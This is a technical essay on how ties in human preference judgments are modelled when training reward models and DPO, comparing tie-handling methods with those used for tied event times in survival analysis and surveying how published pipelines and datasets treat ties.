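Guo and colleagues instead required the loss at the start of training to be at most 1.0 on decisive pairs and at most 1.5 on ties. At zero margin, the first limit requires α to be at most 0.54 and the second requires it to be at least 0.45, which nearly determines their choice of 0.5. Under the Rao-Kupper model, this value implies that equal responses tie 24% of the time. But the limits aren't based on how annotators behave, and the one on ties has little justification. The tie loss is large for small α because of the term −log(θ² − 1), which doesn't depend on the policy and so doesn't affect its gradient.

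The parameter ν can be estimated during training. In DPO-D, for example, the fit raises ν until the predicted share of ties matches the share in the data. But in both of these projects, the researchers decided how many tied pairs to include, so the estimate would partly reflect their sampling. A better source is an unfiltered set of pairs that annotators judged with a tie button.

A tie parameter that is too large makes the fitted margins too large. Suppose equal responses tie 20% of the time and the true difference is 1. DPO-D with ν = 1 then fits a margin of 1.59 to judgments that follow the Davidson model, and DPO-RK with θ = 3 fits 1.46 to judgments that follow the Rao-Kupper model. Ties are rarer than the method assumes, which is also why doubling the split estimate was a mistake in the previous section. A parameter that is too small has the opposite effect.

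Training can also diverge when α is large. In Guo and colleagues' tests with Mistral-7B, values of α from 0.1 to 0.5 gave similar accuracy. On UltraFeedback without ties, training diverged at 0.8 and 1.2. With 20% ties it remained stable, although accuracy fell from 76.9% at 0.5 to 75.3% at 1.2. On Chatbot Arena data, training diverged at 1.2 with or without ties.

They attribute the trouble with a large α to vanishing gradients, but their own formula for decisive pairs doesn't support this. The weight σ(α − m) rises toward 1 as α grows, so decisive pairs push the margin up harder and for longer, while ties pull it back less. That imbalance is a more likely cause, and ties would then help by offsetting some of the push. A value of α that works in one setup may also fail in another because β determines how much the odds between two responses must change to reach a given margin. With the β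 of 0.01 that Guo and colleagues used in their main experiments, a margin of 0.5 requires multiplying the odds by exp(50). With β = 0.1, Chen and colleagues' threshold of 1.10 requires a factor of only exp(11).

### Soft labels and IPO

Soft-label DPO replaces the recorded win with a target probability q. Its loss is −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m), which is lowest at m = log(q/(1 − q)). The minimum is at m = 0 when q = 0.5, the half-label, and at m ≈ 2.20 when q = 0.9. If several annotators judged a pair, q can be the share who preferred the first response, with each tie counted as half a vote.

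Label smoothing uses the same formula but gives every listed winner the same target, such as 0.9. This stops margins from growing without limit, but it treats ties recorded as wins the same as clear wins. With a target of 0.9, such a tie still pushes the margin away from zero. The push starts with a weight of 0.40 instead of 0.50 and ends only when the margin reaches 2.20.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a different loss, which is (m − 1)² for each pair in Raheja and Pochhi's version. The target margin is therefore 1, even if every judgment favors the same response, and a tie recorded as a win has the same target. If ties count as half a win for each response, the best margin for a pair is the share of judgments for the first response minus the share for the second, which is zero when the shares are equal. Unlike the pulls in the table, the pull of such a tie grows in proportion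 to the margin, so IPO corrects a large spurious preference more strongly than a small one.

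## Simulations in which the true effect is known

Real data can show that two methods disagree, but not which of them is right. As Cho and colleagues rounded the survival times of 90 men with cancer of the larynx more and more coarsely, Breslow's estimates moved steadily away from those of their own method. Efron's did too once the rounding was coarse enough. Nobody knows the true effects in these patients, so Cho and colleagues had to use their own method as the standard. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true effect, generates thousands of datasets from it and checks how close each method's estimates are to it.

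Researchers usually look at bias, root-mean-square error and coverage. Bias is the average estimate minus the true value. Root-mean-square error combines bias with the random scatter of the estimates. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true value, so it should be close to 95%.

### Rounded survival times

Hertz-Picciotto and Rockhill (1997), in *Validity and Efficiency of Approximation Methods for Tied Survival Times*, simulated two groups of 25, 50, 250 or 500 subjects each. Event times were exponential, the ratio between the groups' hazards was constant, and nobody left the study early. They grouped the times into intervals with an average of 2.5, 5 or 10 events and fitted the Cox model with three methods of handling ties. Breslow's method underestimated the effect and the Kalbfleisch-Prentice method overestimated it, and both did worse as ties became more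 common. Efron's method was biased by less than 2% even with 25 subjects per group, and by less than 1% with more than 50.

Coverage was between 94% and 96% for all three methods, except with the heaviest ties in the smallest groups. But the Breslow and Kalbfleisch-Prentice intervals missed the true value more often on one side than on the other, which can't be seen from overall coverage.

In *An Efficient Alternative to the Cox Model for Small Time-to-Event Trials*, Mehrotra (2003) measured such errors in 2,000 simulated datasets with 100 subjects per group and a true effect of β = 1.2. The figures are the bias as a percentage of β.

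| Width of the rounding interval | Breslow | Efron | Exact (Kalbfleisch-Prentice) | Discrete (Cox) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | +0.6% | +0.6% | +0.6% | +0.6% |
| 0.02 | −0.9% | +0.6% | +0.7% | +2.3% |
| 0.10 | −6.9% | +0.5% | +1.0% | +8.7% |
| 0.25 | −17.8% | −1.8% | +0.7% | +19.3% |

With the widest intervals, a true hazard ratio of 3.3 comes out at about 2.7 with Breslow's method and 4.2 with the discrete method.

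In this table the exact method is almost unbiased, which conflicts with the 1997 result for Kalbfleisch and Prentice. Huang and colleagues also found almost no bias when they simulated their approximation to the exact method. The 1997 overestimate looks more like the error of the discrete method, so the two papers may have used the same name for different formulas.

The discrete method overestimates the hazard ratio because it estimates an odds ratio instead. If a subject with weight 1 has an 80% chance of getting through an interval without the event, a subject with weight 2 has a 64% chance. Their odds of having the event are 0.25 and 0.5625, so the odds ratio is 2.25, although the hazard ratio is 2. The gap grows as intervals get wider.

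Breslow's error also grows with the true effect. Huang and colleagues simulated a randomized trial with only three follow-up visits, so every event fell on one of three recorded times. With 500 participants, Breslow's method had no noticeable bias when β was 0, but its estimate was 0.115 too low when β was 1 and 0.378 too low when β was 2. Efron's estimates for those two values of β were 0.006 and 0.033 too low.

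### Heavy ties and large differences

Efron's method did well in the 1997 simulation partly because of the design. Every subject had the event, so an average of ten events per interval meant about five intervals for two groups of 25, but about 100 for two groups of 500. In the larger groups, even the "heavy" ties involved only about 1% of the subjects at a time.

Cho and colleagues kept the intervals fixed as the sample grew. The study lasted one unit of time, which they divided into intervals of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.2, so the coarsest setting had five recorded times. They also varied how much the subjects' risks differed. The table shows coverage for samples of 200, with 10,000 simulated datasets per row. The second column is the standard deviation of the log risk weights, which corresponds to the spread of rewards among responses.

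| Interval | Spread of log weights | Breslow | Efron | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 44.1% | 90.8% | 92.2% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4.1% | 49.8% | 90.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.25 | 0.8% | 23.2% | 88.5% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 75.5% |

These figures also give a rough idea of the bias. If an interval contains the true value about half the time, the bias must be about half the interval's width. By that reasoning, Breslow's estimate is about 19% too low in the second row, and Efron's is about 15% too low in the third.

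Efron's method fails here, as it does with a tied pair, because the tied subjects make up too much of the risk set. When risks differ this much, a few subjects hold most of its total weight, and they tend to have the event in the same early interval.

Collecting more data makes coverage worse, because the intervals narrow around the wrong value. In the second row's setting, Breslow's coverage was 85.7% with 50 subjects, 71.3% with 100 and 44.1% with 200. Likewise, if the treatment of ties in a preference dataset were biased, more judgments would make the wrong reward difference look more certain.

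The method of Cho and colleagues had clearly smaller bias and root-mean-square error than Breslow's and Efron's in many settings. The estimates of all three methods scattered about equally, so the improvement came from lower bias. With intervals of 0.1 and a spread of 1.5, coverage was 95.0% for Efron's method and 94.2% for theirs, an exception to their claim that their method has better coverage whenever ties, effects or differences in risk are large. The simulations didn't include the exact method or the Prentice-Gloeckler model, which both did well in Huang and colleagues' trial.

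### When the biased estimate is closer

A method that shrinks estimates toward zero can still have the smallest error. Ohigashi, Orihara and Sugasawa (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference in the Cox Model via Rank-Ordered Likelihood*, simulated 300 subjects with a true effect of 0.30 and recorded their event times in steps of 1 to 28 units. At the coarsest step, the average estimate was 0.272 with Breslow's method, 0.302 with Efron's and 0.337 with the discrete method. But Breslow's root-mean-square error was 0.080, slightly lower than Efron's 0.084, while the discrete method's was 0.102. Shrinking the estimates also reduces their random error, and with a small effect and a modest sample this reduction outweighed the bias.

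The advantage of Breslow's method disappears when effects are large. In Huang and colleagues' trial with 500 participants, Breslow's error was 0.162 and Efron's was 0.168 when β was 0.6, but 0.400 and 0.157 when β was 2. Splitting ties in preference data could likewise reduce the total error when each pair has only one or two judgments, even though it makes the scale too small.

Ohigashi and colleagues also tested a version of the geometric model, in which ties happen when two coins land heads in the same round. It did about as well as the discrete method when ties were common. When there were no ties, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time. They found no consistent advantage over Breslow's formula, even for events that happened in steps.

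### Events that really are simultaneous

In nearly all of these simulations, the tied events had a hidden order that rounding removed. Baer (2026), in *Semiparametric efficient estimation of the Cox regression coefficient*, instead simulated events that were truly tied. Some events could happen at any moment, and the rest happened at exactly three shared moments, where the subjects' characteristics multiplied the odds of the event. Each setting had 1,000 datasets of 500 subjects.

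Efron's method and Cox's discrete method performed about equally well when fewer than half of the events fell on the shared moments. Above that share, the error and coverage of Efron's method steadily worsened. Baer also proves that the discrete method is as efficient as possible in large samples under this model, if the number of shared moments is finite.

The ranking of the two methods is therefore the reverse of Mehrotra's. Efron's method is better when ties come from rounding, and the discrete method is better when the events really happen at the same time. Baer mentions a third possibility, in which what happens at the tied times is unrelated to what happens at other times. Preliminary work suggests that discarding the ties is then best.

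### A reward model trained on simulated judges

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test for preference data. They generated a random reward function for artificial prompts and responses, and simulated judges who followed the Rao-Kupper model. They then trained the same neural network either with the Rao-Kupper loss, treating ties as ties, or with the Bradley-Terry loss, picking a random winner for each tie. For each version, they measured the average absolute error in the fitted reward differences.

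The tie-aware version was closer by 0.0206 for θ = 2, where equal responses tie 33% of the time, by 0.0237 for θ = 5 (67%) and by 0.0353 for θ = 10 (82%). Its advantage therefore grew with the share of ties.

It is hard to say whether these gaps are large, because the paper doesn't report the scale of the true rewards, the number of comparisons, the number of runs or the variation between runs. A gap of 0.035 would matter if typical reward differences were 0.1, but would hardly matter if they were 3.

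The paper's theorem predicts that Bradley-Terry shrinks a given difference at least four times as much at θ = 5 as at θ = 2, and at least six times as much at θ = 10, but the measured gaps grew by only 15% and 71%. The gaps are also very small. At θ = 10, Bradley-Terry should remove about two thirds of a small difference, so if the tie-aware version had been perfect, a gap of 0.035 would imply true differences of only about 0.05 on average. Either the rewards were on very different scales in the three tests, or something besides the shrinkage affected the results, such as random error or incomplete training.

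The choice of baseline also matters, since part of the gap may come from the noise of picking winners at random rather than from the Bradley-Terry model. Liu and colleagues didn't test splitting or discarding ties in this experiment.

The simulated judges also followed exactly the model that the tie-aware version assumed, so its win was to be expected. The result could be different with other judges, because a tie-aware model of the wrong kind can do worse than discarding the ties. Suppose the true difference is 1, and the tie parameters are set so that equal responses tie half the time in both the Davidson and the Rao-Kupper model. If the judges follow the Davidson model, a Rao-Kupper model estimates a difference of 0.66, while discarding the ties gives 1.00. If the judges follow the Rao-Kupper model, a Davidson model estimates 1.54, while discarding the ties gives 1.47.

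### What carries over from survival times to preferences

We can compare the two fields using a single pair, either two subjects with weights 2 and 1 or two responses with a true reward difference of log 2 (0.69). We assume that 15% of the comparisons end in a tie. The table shows the error in the fitted difference with unlimited data. The first row uses the intervals from the odds-ratio example above, where the subject with weight 1 has an 80% chance of getting through each interval.

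| How ties arise | Discard | Split | One win each (Breslow, Efron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded event times | +17% | −2% | −15% |
| Rao-Kupper judges | +16% | −3% | −16% |
| Simultaneous events, Cox's discrete-time model | 0% | −16% | −27% |
| Davidson judges | 0% | −16% | −27% |

Judges with a threshold produce almost the same errors as rounded event times. Discarding ties and counting them as one win each give errors of similar size in opposite directions, as the discrete and Breslow methods do in Mehrotra's simulation. Splitting ties gives a result between the two that is nearly right, as Efron's method does for larger risk sets. Judges who follow Davidson's model correspond exactly to the simultaneous events, and discarding ties is correct for them, just as the discrete method was the better one in Baer's simulation.

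Treating a tie as evidence that two cases are equal therefore shrinks the estimate in every row, and more so as ties become more common. But with the same share of ties, splitting ties shrinks the estimate by only 2% or 3% in the first two rows and by 16% in the last two.

We can't learn from a simulation which row describes human annotators, because the programmer decides how the ties arise. Running more datasets would estimate the error for each kind of judge more precisely, but it wouldn't show which kind real annotators are. They may also fit none of the rows, for example if they call a tie because they can't check either answer. Survival researchers often know from outside information how ties arose. For example, a clinic's visit schedule explains why 307 people have the same recorded date. For preference data, the evidence has to come from the annotators, for example from how often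 they call ties on pairs whose quality difference is known from other judgments.

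## Records of practice: how published pipelines treat ties, and how common they are

Several AI developers have described how their pipelines handled ties. A pipeline can drop a tie because the annotation screen has no button for it, because someone filters it out of the stored judgments, or because the training code skips it.

### Pipelines that let people call a tie

Christiano and colleagues stored each judgment as a pair of probabilities, with 1 and 0 for a win and ½ and ½ for a tie, and left out incomparable clips. With their simulated judge, many Atari ties occurred because some games rarely award points, and two clips in which nobody scored counted as a tie.

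OpenAI also split ties when training the reward model for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a web browser. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) asked people whether one answer was better, worse or equally good overall. They stored the strength of each preference as a score from −1 to 1, but used only its sign to train the reward model. A score of 0 became a label of 0.5, and any other score became a full win, however slight the preference. The 19,578 comparisons they released include the scores, so other researchers can treat the ties differently.

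The WebGPT paper's evaluations also count each tie as half a win. By this measure, people preferred WebGPT's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. That could mean 56% wins and no ties or, for example, 46% wins, 20% ties and 34% losses.

For its next system, InstructGPT, OpenAI collected ties and then discarded them. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI encouraged them to use ties for responses of similar quality. OpenAI trained the reward model on the pairs within each ranking, between six and 36 per prompt, but an appendix notes that "Ties were dropped."

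Dropping a tie from a ranking loses less information than dropping a tied pair that a labeler judged separately. Suppose a labeler sorts nine responses into three groups of three. Nine of the 36 pairs are then ties, and 27 remain. In those 27 pairs, two responses from the same group beat the same responses and lose to the same responses, so the remaining pairs still push their rewards toward the same value.

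### Forced choices with a strength rating

Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a language model, chose between two responses at each turn, and could indicate how strongly they preferred their choice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the datasets include only comparisons with a preference stronger than the weakest available. These comparisons all entered the loss as wins of equal weight. The widely used HH-RLHF dataset therefore excludes many near-ties.

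This filter also weakens a check on the reward scale. Anthropic found that a reward model trained on the helpfulness data was very well calibrated, meaning that the difference between two rewards accurately predicted how often people chose the higher-reward response. But the test comparisons had passed through the same filter as the training data. Suppose the filter removes exactly the ties. In the earlier example of Rao-Kupper judges with θ = 3 and a true reward difference of 1, the model then learns a difference of 1.47 and predicts that the better response wins 81% of the remaining comparisons. This prediction is correct, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though its scale is 47% too large.

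Meta kept comparisons with the weakest preference rating when it trained Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) describes over a million comparisons in which annotators had to pick a response and rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". The loss was −log σ(Δ − m), where Δ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, and the margin m is larger for stronger preferences. A pair marked "unsure" still counted as a win for the chosen response, so training pushed the two rewards apart even if the margin was zero.

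A reward model could learn little from the "negligibly better" labels. On held-out helpfulness data, Meta's helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones. If annotators chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, a perfect reward model would score 54.7% on pairs whose true rewards differed by only 0.19. The developers argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for the final chatbot.

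When a dataset records the strength of each forced choice, researchers can still treat ties differently later. Anyone with Meta's raw data could count the weakest grade as a tie, whichever response the annotator picked, and then fit a Rao-Kupper or Davidson model. Meta also asked annotators whether each response was safe. They judged both responses unsafe in 35% of the safety pairs, which a comparison alone wouldn't show.

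Meta discarded pairs of similar responses before training Llama 3 with DPO. Chen and colleagues also quote the report on Alibaba's Qwen2, whose developers sampled several responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a DPO pair. Because the reward model's scores determined the pair, annotators could not record a tie at this step.

### Datasets from 2025

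Nvidia documents its HelpSteer datasets in unusual detail. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators judge each pair of responses. Annotators chose among six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They could also mark a pair as having no valid response if both answers were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. The researchers left out a tie option to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and to make annotators look more closely at small differences.

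Ties reappeared when the researchers combined the judgments. For each pair, they kept the three most similar grades, removed the pair if these differed by more than two points, and rounded their average to a whole number. The rounded average was zero, a tie, for 22% of the pairs. The researchers excluded these as well, leaving 7,118 pairs.

With three grades, this rule produces a zero only when two annotators slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other. Any stronger disagreement about which response is better exceeds the two-point limit. The training data therefore contain only pairs where all the retained grades favor the same response.

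Keeping only the pairs on which all annotators agree can enlarge the reward scale. Suppose three annotators judge each pair independently, and each follows a Bradley-Terry model in which the two responses differ in reward by Δ. All three prefer the better response exp(3Δ) times as often as all three prefer the worse one, so a Bradley-Terry model trained on the unanimous pairs learns a difference of 3Δ instead of Δ. If Δ is 1, a single annotator prefers the better response 73% of the time, but that response wins 95% of the unanimous pairs.

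Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used the same grades and nearly the same rules for over 40,000 pairs. They released the pairs whose grades average to zero, labeled "A = B", but left them out of reward-model training. The label marks a split vote, because no annotator could grade two responses as equal, but someone who downloads the data could easily take it to mean that annotators found them equal.

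In the same dataset, the share of near-ties seems to depend on how the data were collected. Grades for general, science and coding prompts cluster around −2 and 2, while those for multilingual prompts cluster around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, which supplied annotators for the first three groups, trained them differently from Translated, which supplied those for the fourth. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Scale AI also handled HelpSteer2, where grades cluster around zero, and the coding prompts, whose grades cluster around −2 and 2, also came from ShareGPT.

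Outsiders can check much less about leading commercial models because most of their developers don't disclose their preference pairs, as Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. Even some open datasets list only a winner and a loser, not how much better the winner is. Djuhera and colleagues examined five open DPO datasets, and in four of them a separate reward model scored the listed winner higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. They suggest that some of the recorded choices were arbitrary or involved nearly identical responses.

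Ties can explain only part of this disagreement. UltraFeedback Binarized contains 12.1% ties. If a reward model ordered all the untied pairs correctly and agreed with the arbitrary labels on tied pairs half the time, it would disagree with only about 6% of the labels. The rest of the 20% to 30% disagreement must come from errors in the labels or in the reward model.

The table summarizes how each pipeline treats ties. The last row covers methods that researchers have tested, since none of the other pipelines gives ties their own probability.

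| Pipeline | Could judges call a tie? | What training used | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Yes, or "unable to compare" | Half-labels for ties; no incomparable pairs | Split |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Yes | Half-labels for ties; full wins for the rest | Split |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Yes, within rankings | Untied pairs only | Discard |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 2022 | No; weakest grade was closest | Stronger preferences, equally weighted | Discard |
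| Llama 2, 2023 | No; weakest grade included "unsure" | Every winner, with a margin set by the grade | Force and grade |
| UltraFeedback Binarized, 2023 | GPT-4's scores could be equal | Top response against a random other | Force |
| Llama 3 (DPO), 2024 | Similar responses had weaker labels | Two strongest labels only | Grade, then discard |
| Qwen2 (DPO), 2024 | No human judgment at this step | Highest against lowest reward score | Select extreme pairs |
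| HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 preferences, 2025 | No, but could reject both responses | Pairs with a nonzero average grade | Force and grade, then discard |
| TODO, DPO-RK and DPO-D, 2024–2025 | Ties came from equal or similar scores | Wins and ties, with separate losses | Model |

Developers rarely explain why they handle ties as they do or compare their method with alternatives, so a method's popularity is weak evidence that it works well. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues do give a reason for forcing a choice. They also tested several ways of using preference strengths in training, but that comparison doesn't show what a tie option would have changed.

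### How often ties occur

Published tie rates vary widely because the definitions differ. Guo and colleagues counted the ties in UltraFeedback, its binarized version and a release of Chatbot Arena votes. The table also includes figures for HelpSteer2 and for HH-RLHF, where Liu and colleagues used two language models to look for ties.

| Data | What counts as a tie | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
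| UltraFeedback | Identical scores from GPT-4 | 17.0% |
| UltraFeedback Binarized | Identical scores from GPT-4 | 12.1% |
| Chatbot Arena release | A user's vote for a tie | 29.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Equal helpfulness scores | about 27% |
| HelpSteer2 | Average preference that rounds to zero | 22% |
| HH-RLHF, judged by Llama3-70b | "Yes" when asked if equally good | about 0.5% |
| HH-RLHF, judged by Qwen2-72b | "Yes" when asked if equally good | about 2.2% |

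The UltraFeedback rates depend on how finely GPT-4 scored the responses. The Arena figure comes from people who could vote for a tie, but it doesn't separate ties between good answers from ties between bad ones.

In HelpSteer2, annotators both scored each response and compared the two responses in a pair, so the dataset shows how much the definition of a tie matters. According to Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Pairs with equal scores but a consistent preference make up about 12% of all pairs, so only about 15% tie by both definitions. Another 7.4% have different helpfulness scores but an average preference of zero. Discarding pairs with equal scores would therefore remove quite different pairs than discarding split votes.

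The researchers take the 45.5% as evidence that direct comparisons can reveal differences that a five-point score misses. However, some of these preferences could be chance. If three annotators each picked a slight winner by coin flip, all three would agree 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and the pair would then count as a consistent preference because only the three most similar grades are kept. With five, at least three would always agree. The 45.5% would be stronger evidence if the researchers had compared it with the rate expected from random choices, given the number of annotators for each pair.

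### Two language models look for ties in the same data

Liu and colleagues wanted a dataset with ties but couldn't afford human labels. They gave Llama3-70b and Qwen2-72b the same prompt for each pair in HH-RLHF, asking for a "Yes" or "No" on whether the two responses were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama marked 847 as ties and Qwen marked 3,553.

Qwen marked 3,553 pairs as ties and Llama only 847, so at least 2,706 of Qwen's ties (76%) were pairs that Llama didn't consider tied. Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have used a less strict standard. The prompt didn't define "equally good", so a strict judge could answer "No" whenever one response was even slightly better. A tie parameter estimated from one model's labels might therefore not suit the other's.

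Both counts are far below the 29.4% in the Arena data. One likely reason is Anthropic's filter, which had already removed the comparisons with the weakest preferences. The Arena users were also judging different chatbots, and they could directly choose a tie instead of a winner. We can't tell how much each difference contributes, because nobody in these studies asked people to judge the same HH-RLHF pairs with a tie option.

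The filter left some near-ties in the dataset. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. The preferred reply asks, "What kind of running are you interested in?" The rejected reply asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF gave the two replies an average reward difference of just 0.0027. The crowdworker must still have rated the preference above the weakest grade for the pair to enter the dataset.

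### How pair selection hides ties

The share of ties also depends on how developers choose pairs, as the two UltraFeedback rates show. The dataset has roughly 64,000 prompts with four responses each. This gives six possible pairs per prompt, and the 17.0% rate is calculated over all 383,000 of them. The binarized version keeps one pair per prompt, made up of the top response and a random one of the other three.

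If exactly two of a prompt's four responses share a score, one of the six possible pairs is a tie. The selection rule pairs a top-scoring response with a random one of the other three, so it produces a tie only if the shared score is the highest and the random pick is the other response with that score. If the shared score is equally likely to be at the top, in the middle or at the bottom of the ranking, the probability of a tie is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine instead of one in six. The same proportional reduction would lower 17.0% to 11.3%, close to the actual 12.1%, so the selection rule may explain most of the difference. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses would have produced a tie only if all four scores were equal.

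Selecting from more responses removes even more ties. For their translation experiments, Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence and paired the best with the worst according to an automatic quality score. If true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, two random responses differ by 1.1 on average, and the best and worst of 32 differ by 4.1. For Rao-Kupper judges with θ = 3, the tie probability is 40% at a difference of 1.1 and 4% at a difference of 4.1. For Davidson judges with ν = 1, the corresponding probabilities are 46% and 20%.

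Selection can also go in the other direction. Christiano and colleagues showed judges the pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed most about the winner. These pairs may be close in quality or just unfamiliar to the reward models, so the share of ties among them may differ from the share among random pairs.

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses can still match two equally good ones, because the scores may be inaccurate. Suppose all 32 responses to an easy question are correct and equally good, but the reward model's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest and lowest scores will still differ by about 2.1 on average. The pipeline then records a clear winner for a pair that people might have called a tie.

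## Human judgments collected with a tie option

Four people judged each of the 10,461 pairs in MultiPref, so unlike a dataset with one judgment per pair, it can show whether different people call the same pair a tie. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that each pair went to two experts and two crowdworkers from a pool of 227 annotators. Annotators could call one response clearly or slightly better, or call a tie, which they did in 26.3% of judgments.

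### Ties and split votes

Zhang and colleagues based their study of diverging preferences partly on MultiPref. They counted a pair as diverging if some annotators preferred one response and some the other, but left out pairs where every vote was a tie or a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs qualified, including 11% where each response was clearly preferred by at least one annotator. In one diverging pair, the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long.

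They compared these with "high-agreement ties", pairs that a majority of annotators called a tie. With four annotators, a majority is at least three, so one may still have had a preference.

Split votes can come from noise as well as from differences in taste. Suppose four annotators share a true reward difference of 1, and each calls a tie 26% of the time and otherwise votes as Bradley-Terry predicts. Both responses would then get at least one vote in 55% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues' rate of 39% is lower, although it excludes some mild disagreements, so the rate alone is compatible with shared preferences and noisy judgments.

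Their stronger evidence comes from reading the pairs. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as the level of detail, the complexity of the answer or an ambiguous prompt. In MultiPref, 20% involved formatting, and another 20% involved two responses that refused the request in different ways. Three of the researchers independently classified the same pairs and agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.59. The categories describe how the responses differ, but they don't show whether each annotator would vote the same way again, so they can't distinguish a stable taste from noise.

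### How reward models score ties and splits

The table shows the average probability that several Bradley-Terry reward models gave to the response they scored higher. Skywork is a public model with 27 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues trained the others from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. HelpSteer2 ties are pairs in which most annotators gave both responses the same helpfulness score.

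| Reward model | Test data | Pairs with an agreed winner | Majority ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Trained on every annotation | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Skywork | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Trained on majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Trained on every annotation | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Skywork's 0.76 corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.2 between responses that most people found equal. Training on every annotation brings the MultiPref ties closer to 0.5, but it also lowers the figure for agreed winners. The reward difference falls from about 0.66 to 0.32 for ties and from 1.32 to 0.71 for agreed winners. The difference for ties is therefore roughly half that for agreed winners in both cases, and the main effect is a smaller reward scale.

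The reward models gave score differences on diverging pairs much like those on pairs with an agreed winner. For example, a model trained to predict the averaged HelpSteer2 scores gave average differences of 1.57 for agreed winners, 0.86 for ties and 1.22 for diverging pairs. Some of the difference on diverging pairs is reasonable, since a three-to-one vote counts as diverging but still favors one response. However, the average rose to 1.34 on pairs where annotators clearly preferred opposite responses.

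Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a small reward difference could identify these sharply divided pairs. They measured this with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so divided pairs tended to have slightly larger reward differences than other pairs.

Their alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward instead of a single number. A sampled difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a clear preference. This resembles the Rao-Kupper threshold, except that the noise is normally distributed and its size depends on the responses. When two responses have equal means, small variances produce mostly ties, while large variances produce clear preferences in both directions. The model's AUROC was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2,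 a modest improvement. It picked the response annotators preferred about as often as the Bradley-Terry model did (66.4% and 66.3% on MultiPref).

Zhang and colleagues also used a language model to judge the pairs. On MultiPref, it named a winner for 73% of the pairs with an agreed winner, 43% of the majority ties and 74% of the diverging pairs. A pipeline that gets its tie labels from such a judge would therefore mark many of the pairs that people consider equal as ties, but it would record a winner for most of the pairs that people disagree about. The judge identified ties less often on HelpSteer2, where it named a winner for 52% of them.

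### Why averaging hides the difference

A Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish a pair that everyone calls a tie from one that splits annotators evenly, because both have a target probability of 0.5.

The models with a tie outcome hardly help. With four annotators, the likelihoods under the Davidson model are

- four ties: (2ν/D)⁴ = (2ν)⁴/D⁴
- two votes each: (exp(Δ/2)/D)² · (exp(−Δ/2)/D)² = 1/D⁴.

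The factor (2ν)⁴ doesn't depend on the rewards, so for a given ν both pairs provide the same evidence about Δ. Under the Rao-Kupper model, a tie counts as much as two opposing wins, so the four ties pull Δ toward zero twice as strongly as the split vote. The best-fitting Δ is still zero for both pairs. The remaining difference between the pairs affects only the tie parameter, which they normally share with the rest of the dataset.

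Averaging also discards information about how many people would be happy with either answer. Suppose half of all users prefer A by 2 and the other half prefer B by 2. Rao-Kupper annotators with θ = 3 would call this pair a tie 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a pair that everyone finds equal. Averaging gives both pairs a label of 0.5, but a developer who keeps the separate counts could notice the difference and train the assistant to ask how much detail the user wants.

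### Whether forced choices on ties are coin flips

The earlier calculations assumed that annotators without a tie button choose at random whenever they would have called a tie. They might instead choose by whatever slight difference they perceive. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge perceives some difference even when it is below the threshold, and a judge who went by its direction would prefer the first response with probability σ(Δ), as in Bradley-Terry. Under Luce's axiom, removing the tie option from the Davidson model gives the same probability.

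The table compares these possibilities for a true difference of 1, with θ = 3 or ν = 1.

| Judges | How they choose when forced | Would-be ties won by the better response | Fitted Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | At random | 50% | 0.77 |
| Rao-Kupper | By the perceived difference | 62% | 1.00 |
| Davidson | At random | 50% | 0.50 |
| Davidson | According to Luce's axiom | 73% | 1.00 |

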